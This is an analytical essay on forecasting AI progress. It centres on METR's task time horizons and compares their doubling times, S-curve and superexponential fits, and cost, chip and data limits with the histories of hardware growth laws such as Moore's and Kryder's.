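In a clarification published by METR (2026) in January 2026, Thomas Kwa, one of the 2025 paper's main authors, explains that the horizon is the amount of human labour a model can replace with a 50% chance of success. Readers often take it to be how long an AI can work alone, but Kwa notes that models are usually much faster than people on the tasks they solve.

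### Three doubling times and a change of tasks

METR first estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 (3.3-fold growth a year), and possibly faster since 2024. Later estimates put the doubling time at about four months (about sevenfold a year) and then 3.6 months (tenfold a year).

Part of the change comes from the tasks used to measure progress. The original set, Time Horizon 1 (TH1), had few long tasks, so in January 2026 METR replaced it with an enlarged version, TH1.1. METR (2026) re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models on the new set, partly because some of the others were no longer available. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days on TH1 to 131 days on TH1.1, which raised estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold even though the models hadn't changed. Since 2019, the doubling time was 196 days, close to the original estimate of seven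 months.

In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that the newer set was already nearly saturated too. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, then used new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In November 2026 they estimated the doubling time at about 3.6 months and put the best public models at up to 27 hours.

The 2025 paper allows a rough out-of-sample test. The best horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Doubling every seven months would have brought it to about seven hours by November 2026, and doubling every four months to 32 hours. The measured 27 hours is much closer to the four-month figure, though it comes from different tasks. The seven-month law therefore failed because progress was faster than it predicted, which never happened to a hardware law at its claimed rate.

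### How robust the horizons are

Outside analysts have tested whether METR's assumptions produce the trend. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although some tasks had few successful human attempts and some had none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that multiplies every task's time by the same factor raises the whole line on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. The slope would be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, because the long tasks would then be harder than their times suggest. This possible bias remains untested.

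Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks with a flexible curve, and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes and then rose steadily. A model whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

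The best models crossed most of that easy stretch between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and the end of 2024. Part of the speed-up that METR dates to about that time may come from the scale. Growth since then has covered the harder stretch, so it is better evidence of progress.

METR has also corrected its own mistakes. Until March 3, 2026, its software added a penalty to the fit that pulled the estimates away from the best match to the data. The effect matters most for the newest models, which solve nearly every task and so leave little data to estimate their horizons.

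### Cotra's forecast

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a longtime AI forecaster now at METR, publicly forecast the longest horizon any model would have at the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains her reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, then the leading model, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes under TH1, which she used because TH1.1 did not appear until the end of January. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Because growth might have sped up, she chose a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of less than about 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than about 40.

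By March 5 she thought this was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6, released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours on TH1.1, compared with 5 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.5. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so its low end was no better than the estimate for Opus 4.5. She didn't take the 12 hours literally and relied more on the tasks themselves. Of the 19 tasks in the set that would take a person over eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time. She now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure them.

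So far the measurements are closer to her January forecast. METR's November figure of 27 hours is just above her median and far below 100 hours. But it comes from a new set of tasks, so it is harder to compare with earlier figures. If the horizon had started at 12 hours in February and doubled every 3.6 months, it would have reached about 75 hours by late November. Either the 12-hour estimate was too high, which its interval allows, or the new tasks give lower horizons for equally capable models. Her March guess was about the kind of tasks in the older set, so the 27-hour figure doesn't refute it.

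She also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour debugging job, but they can split up a month-long project. If most long projects are bundles of shorter tasks, a model that reliably handles 80 hours of work might manage projects of any size. Horizons would then jump, partly because long projects can be divided. She expects that some projects will still need one mind that understands the whole.

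### Shorter horizons inside the companies

Ramez Naam, a technologist known for his forecasts of solar prices, objects that in-house data from OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons than METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. That would put their 50% horizon on such work under three hours, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

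One reply is that the two numbers measure different work. METR's tasks come with full instructions and an automatic check, and the people it timed were new to them. An employee who knows the company's code can do in two hours what takes a newcomer much longer, so the same model will have a shorter horizon when it is measured against employees' times. Consistent with this, Cotra thought that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours in March on extremely well-specified jobs, such as writing a C compiler.

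The other reply is that the time horizon of OpenAI's agents has grown about as fast as the one METR measures, though it is far shorter. The agents completed only 23% of the same class of tasks in March. If the tasks take three hours and β = 1, METR's formula converts the March and October success rates into horizons of 0.9 and 2.6 hours, a doubling every 4.6 months. The calculation is rough, and researchers may have handed over harder tasks as the agents improved.

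Naam is therefore right that the headline figure of 27 hours overstates, by a large factor, the length of ordinary job that an AI can take over. His objection matters less for the trend, because a constant tenfold gap delays any given horizon by 3.3 doublings, or about a year at METR's current rate.

### One acceleration or several

Capability measures other than time horizons have also sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues had done with cost data, and compared the forecasts of eight kinds of curve with the six months that followed. A single straight line forecast less accurately than another kind of curve on three of the four measures: ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, and an index of mathematics tests.

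Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For ECI alone, Epoch AI estimated that reasoning models gained 14 points a year and other models 6. Several curves that bend upwards continuously did almost as well, so the data aren't enough to determine the shape of the growth.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no speed-up. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warns that progress elsewhere may not have accelerated as much. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the test might have missed a break in the trend.

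In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger split the ECI trend by company and found that the industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, since Anthropic's models showed none that year. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025, and its models then took the lead. Each company sped up only once, and he suspects that Anthropic did so by moving to large-scale reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had earlier, although others credit AI's help with research.

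The loss curves make his reading more plausible. OpenAI's scores began rising rapidly in 2024 while its pretraining loss stayed flat, and its loss began to fall quickly only in 2026. Anthropic kept reducing its loss, and its scores jumped later. Each company seems to have broken its own trend when it turned to the stage of training it had neglected, and a company can do that only once for each stage.

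### Where the hardware laws fit

The four questions asked of the hardware laws apply here too.

| Curve | Quantity and claimed rate | Test begins | Who measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling law of 2020 | Loss, falling 11% for ten times the compute | 2020 | AI companies | Redefined in 2022 |
| Compute trend of 2018 | Compute in the largest training runs, doubling every 3.4 months | 2018 | OpenAI, then Epoch AI | Slowed |
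| OpenAI's loss by date | Loss on OpenAI's own code, falling 0.156 a year since February 2026 | November 2026 | OpenAI | Too new to test |
| Time horizon | Human time for tasks that models complete half the time, doubling every 7 months | March 2025 | METR | Grew faster than claimed |

Scaling laws most resemble Dennard scaling. Both relate what engineers put in to what they get out, with no dates, and both let companies plan the next generation with some confidence. But Dennard derived his rules from the physics of transistors, so engineers could see that the rules would fail when voltage could not keep falling. There is no agreed theory of why loss falls with the exponent it does, so a developer might learn that a scaling law has stopped working only after paying to train a model that performs worse than predicted.

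Of the AI trends, growth in training compute most resembles Moore's law, because companies plan around it and fear falling behind. But it depends mostly on larger budgets, whereas Moore's law paid for itself for decades because each generation made transistors cheaper.

OpenAI's loss curve looks more like the later years of Kryder's law. Disk density grew very slowly while heat-assisted recording was delayed, then by about 23% a year once it arrived. The similarity suggests that the rate since February may not last. The comparison is imperfect because disk makers had only one new technology to wait for, while laboratories that train models can try many changes at once, perhaps with AI doing some of the work.

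Time horizons are most like Huang's law. Both combine the effects of better chips, more spending and better algorithms in one number, both improve fastest on the work that developers target, and what each one counts has changed over time. But Nvidia chooses how to measure its own products, whereas METR sells no models, reports results on both its old and new task sets, and publishes its mistakes.

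## How much weight a fitted AI curve deserves

The hardware laws suggest a short argument against trusting the curves fitted to AI progress:

1. Named growth laws usually slowed.
2. AI curves are the same kind of thing as those laws.
3. AI progress will therefore slow down soon.

Much of this argument's appeal is that anyone can make it without knowing anything about AI. But its conclusion includes a date that appears in neither premise.

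### What the hardware record supports

Growth laws tend to slow, though the evidence is thin. Kryder's law, Koomey's law and most versions of Moore's law clearly slowed. Huang's law held in its weaker version, and nobody can test Neven's. These five famous laws are also not a random sample. People tend to name a trend after an unusually fast stretch, so a newly famous rate is probably somewhat too high. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is the fastest it has published and may partly reflect luck. That is a reason to expect growth a little below that rate, but not a stall. METR's first estimate was too low, however, as time horizons grew faster than the seven-month doubling it published in 2025.

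AI curves partly resemble the hardware laws, since they are also lines through past data that companies work to stay on. But Nguyen and Fithian point out that a time horizon, unlike the quantity in Moore's law, is a statistical estimate and not a direct measurement of anything physical. Capability can't be counted the way an engineer counts the bits on a square inch of disk. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in roughly straight lines over the same years in which time horizons rise exponentially. Whether growth is exponential therefore depends partly on the chosen scale, so a prediction that exponential growth can't last has to specify the units.

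The causes differ as well. Disk density slowed because very small grains lose their magnetisation, and energy efficiency slowed because voltages stopped falling. Neither problem has an obvious counterpart in training a model. Hardware and AI both face rising costs, however. Spending on training has to roughly triple every year to keep compute growing at its present rate. Rising costs are a better reason to expect a slowdown than the history of hard disks, because people can check them against budgets.

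### From "will slow" to "soon"

Even if AI progress must slow eventually, we can't tell from the hardware record when it will. Efficiency gains had slowed about eleven years before Koomey and his colleagues published their trend. Growth in disk density slowed five to seven years after Kryder's law got its name. Moore's two-year doubling lasted at least three decades after he forecast it.

It also matters whether "soon" means few years or few doublings. Kryder's five good years contained about two and a half doublings, and Moore's three decades about fifteen. If AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, they go through two and a half doublings in nine months and fifteen in four and a half years. Doublings are the right unit if growth ends when engineers have used up a certain number of improvements, and years are if it ends when money or patience runs out. The record of the hardware laws isn't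 enough to tell which is right.

Forecasters have often predicted too early that a trend would turn. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, ranked the worst cases. The projections of birth rates and solar power described earlier came third and second, and a forecast about METR's time horizons came first.

### A turning point in the past

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's data in *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially* and found that the curve's midpoint had already passed. A standard S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the midpoint. The best models then had time horizons of five to six hours, so the fit implies a ceiling of at most about twelve hours.

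The result depended on the measure of fit. METR fits its line to the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. The S-curve was fitted by minimising squared errors in hours. By that measure, overestimating a four-minute horizon by a factor of two is an error of four minutes, while missing a five-hour horizon by 20% is an error of an hour and counts 225 times as much. A few recent models therefore largely determined the curve.

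The paper's second model was more elaborate. It split capability into base skills and reasoning, gave each its own S-curve and multiplied them. The accompanying proof covers any number k of S-curves, spaced α apart:

f(x) = σ(x − α) · σ(x − 2α) · … · σ(x − kα), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

Each factor grows like e^x well before its midpoint and stays close to 1 well after it. While r factors are still growing, the product grows like e^(rx). Each time a factor levels off, r falls by one, and growth stops when the last one levels off. Overlapping S-curves can therefore look like one long exponential, but only until researchers run out of new ones. The main uncertainty was whether they would find another method as productive as reasoning, and the model was built on the assumption that they would not.

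New models soon passed the simple S-curve's ceiling. According to the update log in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on February 20. METR first put its horizon at about 14.5 hours and corrected the figure to about 12 in March, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. That result alone would not have refuted the curve. METR later found that Opus 4.6's horizon drops to 7 hours 11 minutes when tasks with public solutions are excluded. The fit is also fragile enough that a strictly better performance can lower the estimate. If Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9, because a steeper curve would then fit the data.

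The later readings are harder to dismiss. Metavert reports that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours in May, and Kinniment and colleagues put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November. The two-part model has fared somewhat better, because it stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Growth from 16 hours to 27 does not look like a plateau, but the evidence against this model is weaker because METR warns that its older tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the November figure comes from new tasks.

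METR had declined to fit S-curves because small changes in the early data produce very different ceilings, and this problem applies to both models.

Ge and his co-authors wrote that they wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to offer a rigorous forecast. They also acknowledged testing their curves only on the data used to fit them. Their forecast of an early turn failed, but they were right that a good fit does not establish exponential growth.

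### Four curves with the same past

A statistical analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, makes that point more carefully. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty b and a constant a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and the chance of success is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need for it, plus a random amount because tasks of the same length can differ greatly in difficulty. The analysis then fits four curves to ability against release date. A straight line makes the horizon grow exponentially. A quadratic bends upwards, a power law can bend either way, and an S-curve levels off.

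All four curves fitted about equally well, but the dates they imply for reaching long horizons are years apart. Their scores for predicting data left out of the fit differed by at most six points, which the analysis treats as a tie.

| Shape of ability over time | Horizon of one month (95% range) | Horizon of 125 years (95% range) |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
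| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| S-curve | Almost never | Almost never |

Some forecasters use the longer threshold to mark the point at which AI could take over coding entirely. Fitting a quadratic instead of a straight line brings the projected date forward by 31 months. Other choices matter less; on the straight line, two defensible ways to define success in 80% of attempts give dates 20 months apart.

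Thomas Kwa of METR objected that the data go back to 2019 and that the other shapes would probably fit the early years badly. After the analysis added the older models, the scores were even closer together, within three points. But the older data also added a visible kink, which no single smooth curve fits well.

METR's November result doesn't settle the matter either. The table's dates make sense only if a month means about 730 hours. Growing from 27 hours and doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon would reach 730 hours in about April 2028. That date falls inside the 95% ranges of the straight line, the power law and the quadratic. The result counts only against the S-curve, and only if that growth continues until then.

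The disagreement is much more about the shape of the curve than about the recent rate. The straight line gives a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's figure, and ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time barely changes when the analysis allows for uncertain human times, so a forecaster can put real weight on the recent rate. But different curves fit the data equally well, which makes forecasts several years out less certain, because the shape of the curve matters more there than its current slope.

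### Growth faster than exponential

Some forecasters expect the curve to bend upwards. Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before, and METR's estimates look like that. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months, or about 110 days. These four numbers are not independent, because the periods overlap and METR changed its tasks between estimates.

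If each doubling takes a fixed fraction r of the time the previous one took, and the next takes T, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

T + rT + r²T + … = T/(1 − r).

If the first doubling takes T = 3.6 months and each one after it is 10% shorter than the last, all the doublings together take 36 months, so the curve reaches infinity in November 2029. An infinite disk density would be absurd, but an infinite time horizon could mean that the length of a task no longer limits what a model can do. Even so, the formula gives no reason to believe that the 10% will hold. The analysis of four curves also tried a shape that reaches infinity, and its estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contain almost no information about that date.

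One such forecast has already failed. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario from the AI Futures Project, included a faster-than-exponential line for the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time. A commenter in a thread by tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, pointed out that the line reached four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's 80% horizon that August was 25 minutes. By METR's estimate, the best model had reached only about 42 minutes at the end of the year, roughly a sixth of the forecast. Growth sped up, but by far less than the line implied.

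A shift to a steeper straight line, such as the one that came with reasoning models, can also look like a continuous curve, and Epoch AI could barely distinguish the two in its tests. Doubling times should stop shrinking if reasoning was a one-time change, but keep shrinking if progress itself speeds up later progress. The mechanism usually proposed for that is AI doing AI research.

There is some evidence that AI is speeding up its own development. METR had access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), whose conclusions Mowshowitz (2026) summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It concluded that AI probably accounted for most of the increase,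 and it saw no bottleneck that would stop AI's contribution from growing.

Outsiders can't check the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's suspected one-time move to large-scale reinforcement learning is a rival explanation that fits the same dates. The assessment gives forecasters good reason to allow for an upward bend, but too little information to estimate how sharp it would be.

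### How long a trend lasts if you know nothing about it

Alexander offers a rule for someone who can't judge any of these causes. It goes by the name Lindy's law, and it says to expect a trend to last about as long as it has lasted already. Suppose a trend has run for a years and we happen to observe it at a random moment in its life. The share of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and its total life is a/u. It ends within the next t years if a/u is less than a + t, which means that u is greater than a/(a + t). The chance of that is

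P(ends within t) = t/(a + t).

Setting t equal to a gives one half, so "about as long" is the median remaining lifetime. The average is infinite, because a few trends in this model last enormously long. Alexander illustrates the formula with a geyser. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, the chance of an eruption in the next hour is 86%. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, the chance is about one in 900 million.

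For AI he takes a = 7, counting from 2019, the year most people say the scaling era began. The chance that the trend ends within two years is then 2/(7 + 2), or 22%. He offers this as the default for people who treat AI as a black box, though he thinks understanding the process is better. The default puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims the end is near.

The answer depends heavily on when the trend began.

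| Trend | Age in late 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress since 2019, as Alexander counts it | 7 years | 22% |
| Faster growth in capabilities since about the end of 2024 | 2 years | 50% |
| Faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February 2026 | 0.8 years | 71% |

All three rows use the formula correctly, because they describe different trends. Progress in general could well continue even if the recent pace does not. The formula also doesn't predict whether growth will speed up or slow down when a trend ends. Time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that trend ended when growth sped up. An optimist about AI could cite the same 50% as the chance of a further acceleration.

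### The rule applied to the four laws

We can test the rule on the hardware laws by asking what a forecaster would have concluded when each law was named.

| Law | Age when named | What happened | Chance the rule gave that outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kryder's | 49 years | Slowed within about 7 years | 13% |
| Koomey's | 63 years, or so people thought | Had slowed 11 years earlier | None, since the age was wrong |
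| Huang's, 2-year version | 5 years | Still running 7 years later | 42% |
| Neven's, at its early pace | 5 months | Ended within 5 months | 50% |

In the row for Neven's law, "ended" means that the pace of early 2019 did not continue. Keeping up that pace until October 2019 would have required a chip about 2^50 times harder to simulate than the one from May, which 53 qubits can't deliver.

The rule failed on Kryder's law because 49 years of growth made the trend look safe. On Koomey's law, the rule would have worked with the right data. A forecaster who had looked only at data since 2000 would have seen an eleven-year-old trend with a doubling time of 2.6 years, and growth was still close to that rate twelve years later. Anyone who applies the rule to an AI trend has to check that the trend hasn't already broken.

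Three usable cases are too few to confirm or refute the rule. Even if it were exactly right, at least one of three trends would end as surprisingly early as Kryder's about a third of the time (1 − 0.875³ ≈ 0.33). The test could at most have exposed a badly wrong rule, such as one that predicted that every trend would last only another year or two.

The rule may also overestimate how long named laws will last, because it assumes that we come across a trend at a random moment. People name trends when growth is most impressive, which may well be late in the trend's life. METR's curve has become famous in much the same way. It seems fair to expect a slightly earlier end than the rule predicts, though nobody has enough cases to say how much earlier.

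### Weight from causes

The best alternative is to work out what produces the growth and what each part costs to continue. Alexander gives two examples. Forecasters can model an epidemic from its rate of spread and the number of people left to infect. The airspeed record stopped at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. A good engineer could have worked out where ramjets reach their limit, and a good economist could have worked out that no country would pay for whatever came next.

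Compute is the best understood of the three things that drive the AI curves, because chips, buildings and electricity have prices. If spending has to triple every year, it grows 27-fold in three years. A forecast of three more years at the present rate is therefore a claim about what companies will pay, which people can debate without any theory of intelligence.

Training methods are harder to forecast, but the compute they use sometimes shows when the growth they produce must slow. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a 2026 forum post, predicted that growth in time horizons would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. If reinforcement learning starts at 20% of total compute and grows tenfold a year while the total grows fivefold, it reaches 80% after two years, and its growth is soon limited to that of the total.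 Growth that comes from shifting compute towards a new method is therefore temporary. METR saw no slowdown up to November 2026, but the forecast also covers 2027.

The third driver is the kind of work, since reinforcement learning does best on checkable tasks like METR's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 narrowly above the required standard, which models a year earlier had clearly missed. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

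Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) quantifies the gap between benchmarks and real research inside OpenAI and Google. The 80% horizons that forecasters derive from capability scores are 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own. Naam also reports that between June and October OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. A constant gap would only delay the same growth, but a widening one would mean that horizons for real work grow more slowly. Four months of data from one company aren't enough to tell which is true, but either way METR's curve deserves more weight as a forecast of checkable programming tasks than of research as a whole.

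Knowing the causes of a trend doesn't guarantee a good forecast. Kryder was nearly right about the density at which the old technology would stop improving, but he expected its replacement about ten years too early. Koomey expected efficiency gains to continue because physics left room for them, but they had already slowed. Solar power models that included costs and limits did worse than a straight line. Knowing the causes helped most when forecasters could identify an input that had already stopped improving, as Horowitz and his colleagues did with voltage in 2005. For AI, the inputs to watch are spending and the share of compute left to shift.

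### A forecast for November 2027

A forecaster can combine these considerations by writing down several cases and giving each a weight. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon after t months is

h(t) = 27 · 2^(t/T),

where T is the doubling time in months. Doubling every 3.6 months gives about 270 hours a year later, and a return to METR's original seven months gives about 89. Two further cases are worth including. In one, doubling takes four times as long as now, about the slowdown that disk density suffered. In the other, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last.

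| Case | November 2027 | November 2028 | November 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 390 hours | 37,000 hours | Infinite |
| Doubling every 3.6 months | 270 hours | 2,700 hours | 28,000 hours |
| Doubling every 7 months | 89 hours | 290 hours | 950 hours |
| Doubling every 14.4 months | 48 hours | 86 hours | 150 hours |

One year ahead, the upward bend raises the exponential forecast by less than half, but after two years it multiplies the forecast by almost fourteen. The choice of shape, which the data can't settle, therefore matters little for a one-year forecast but outweighs everything else in a three-year one.

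The duration rule can supply starting weights. If the current pace has lasted two years, the rule gives a one in three chance that it changes within a year. One forecaster might therefore give 65% to the current pace, 15% to seven months, 10% to the disk-like slowdown and 10% to the upward bend. Another, who thinks that companies have been using up one-off gains, might choose 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%, in the same order.

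Measurement error has to go in too. METR's intervals often extend a factor of two either way, and the error applies to both the starting value and the later reading. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its previous set and estimated the rest. Together the two errors give a standard deviation of about 0.7 doublings. Spreading each case out by that much and adding them up according to their weights gives:

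| Forecaster | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Current pace only | 270 hours | 150–510 hours |
| Mostly the current pace | 230 hours | 60–500 hours |
| Expects one-off gains to run out | 150 hours | 46–450 hours |

Mixing the cases lowers the median somewhat, but mainly extends the range downwards. The two mixed forecasts differ less than their weights suggest, and a result of 200 hours would be plausible under both. Cotra did something similar, though less formally, when she chose 24 hours as her median for the end of 2026.

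The weights should change as measurements arrive. Each new weight is the old weight times the probability of the new reading under that case, rescaled so that the weights add up to 100%. Suppose METR reports 50 hours in May 2027. A seven-month doubling implies almost exactly that, while the current pace implies 86. The first forecaster's weight on the current pace would fall only from 65% to 56%, and the weight on seven months would rise from 15% to 24%, because one reading with an error of this size is weak evidence about which curve is right. By November 2028 the two cases will be more than three doublings apart, so a single reading should be enough to distinguish them.

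## How growth curves end

A future METR reading could show that time horizons are growing more slowly without showing why, and what happens next depends on the cause. Growth in disk density began to recover once Seagate had heat-assisted recording working, but clock speeds never resumed their old growth because voltage stayed where it was. The records so far show seven ways that growth ends, each with its own sign in the data.

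| Ending | Sign in the data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physical limit | Rival makers stall near the same value although they keep spending on the next step | Perpendicular disk recording |
| Economic limit | The quantity still rises, but the cost of each unit stops falling | Transistors since about 2012 |
| End of a rule | Two quantities that used to improve together separate | Transistor counts and clock speeds |
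| Factor used up | One contribution to growth shrinks to almost nothing while the others continue | Instruction overhead in Nvidia's chips |
| Metric saturated or retired | Scores bunch at the top of the scale, or the publisher changes the measure | METR's first set of tasks |
| Replacement | Sales of the old technology fall while a rival takes over its work | Disks in phones and laptops |
| Break upward | The doubling time shortens and stays short | DNA sequencing in 2008 |

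The versions of Moore's law ended for different reasons. The speed version depended on Dennard scaling and ended with it, while the cost version reached an economic limit. Koomey's law also ended with Dennard scaling. Kryder's law reached the physical limit of perpendicular recording. Huang's law still holds in its weaker version, but Nvidia has used up some of the factors behind it and kept its own version going by changing the metric. Neven's law has no defined curve that could end, but its early 2019 pace probably depended on a factor that Google's engineers soon used up.

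These endings overlap because a physical limit usually applies to one design, and money and engineering then determine how soon the next design arrives. A forecaster needs to estimate both the limit and the timing, and Kryder got only the limit roughly right.

### Steps instead of one S-curve

Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis found in *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005) that a single S-curve poorly described the performance histories of 14 technologies for computer memory, monitors, printers and data transfer. People who expect AI progress to level off usually picture such a curve, but performance in these technologies tended to stay flat for long periods and then jump. Some rival technologies overtook each other more than once and others never did, contrary to the textbook account, in which a new technology starts out worse than the old one, overtakes it once and stays ahead.

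Some of the steps may come from how people measure progress. The best product on the market remains the best until somebody ships a better one, so even smooth progress in a laboratory would produce small steps in the sales record. That can't easily explain plateaus lasting many years, though. Anyone who fits an S-curve during such a plateau will mistake it for the ceiling.

The air-speed record is a chain of this kind. Astral Codex Ten describes it as three or four generations of engine, each of which improved until it reached its limits and the next replaced it. A propeller aircraft reached 755 kilometres per hour in 1939. Jets soon passed that, and in 1976 the SR-71, whose engines worked partly as ramjets at high speed, reached about 3,530. The record rose 4.7-fold in 37 years and has not changed in the 50 years since. The X-15, a rocket plane, had flown twice as fast in 1967, but it doesn't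 count for this record because a bomber carried it into the air. Going faster under the record's rules was also physically possible, but no country had enough reason to pay for it.

A chain of S-curves can look exponential for a long time. If a new technology arrives every D years and each has a ceiling c times as high as the last, the long-run doubling time is

D · ln 2 / ln c.

Kryder estimated that iron-platinum could store ten times as much data as earlier alloys. If a new material allows a tenfold increase in density every ten years, density can double every 3 years on average, but the doubling time rises to 6 years if each new material takes twenty years to arrive. A late material can therefore halve the growth rate even if it eventually performs as well as promised.

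OpenAI's pretraining loss has so far looked more like a step than an S-curve. It barely moved for almost three years, then fell quickly in 2026. Someone who fitted an S-curve to it in late 2025 would have concluded that the gains from pretraining were over.

### What AI developers could run out of

Money is the first constraint to check, because spending on training has to roughly triple every year. At 2025 prices, a campus with one gigawatt of power costs about $40 billion, and the first campuses of that size for a single AI company were due in 2026. A company that spent $40 billion that year and tripled its spending annually would need $120 billion in 2027, $360 billion in 2028 and more than $1 trillion in 2029, which is more than any company has ever invested in a year. The 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* similarly argues that scaling at the current pace would cost trillions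 of dollars after 2030.

A lack of demand is not yet limiting growth. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, though that capacity is also growing fast. According to *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li), the capacity of the world's AI chips for running agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while their raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. If growth had reached an economic limit, capacity would go unsold or its price would fall. In a shortage, developers have to choose between serving customers and training new models.

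The supply of chips sets a later limit. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, more slowly than during the surge of 2023. Epoch AI, which published all three of these estimates, estimated in 2024 that the computation used in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year. The two rates can't both last, because the largest run would need a growing share of all the chips.

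Suppose that share is now 5%. If the run's compute grows 4.5-fold a year and chip sales grow 2.5-fold, the share grows 1.8-fold a year and reaches half in about four years. Starting from 2%, it would take about five and a half. These dates are rough, because chips last for years and a run occupies them for only months. But at some point around 2030, the growth of training compute would have to fall towards 2.5-fold a year, which is about 40% fewer doublings a year.

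Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that by 2030 companies could probably train a model with about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4 used. Electric power was the tightest constraint, followed by chips. The estimate assumes companies are willing to pay for such a model, so it is an upper limit on growth, not a forecast.

Text may run short sooner. Under Hoffmann's formula, 4.5 times the compute calls for about 2.1 times the text. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos et al., 2024) put the usable stock of public human text at around 300 trillion tokens and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained the smallest Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. If training sets grew 2.1-fold a year from there, they would reach 300 trillion in 2028. OpenAI's loss fell faster in 2026, so a shortage of text was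 not holding OpenAI back that year. Developers can also generate text with other models, but nobody knows how far that will extend the supply.

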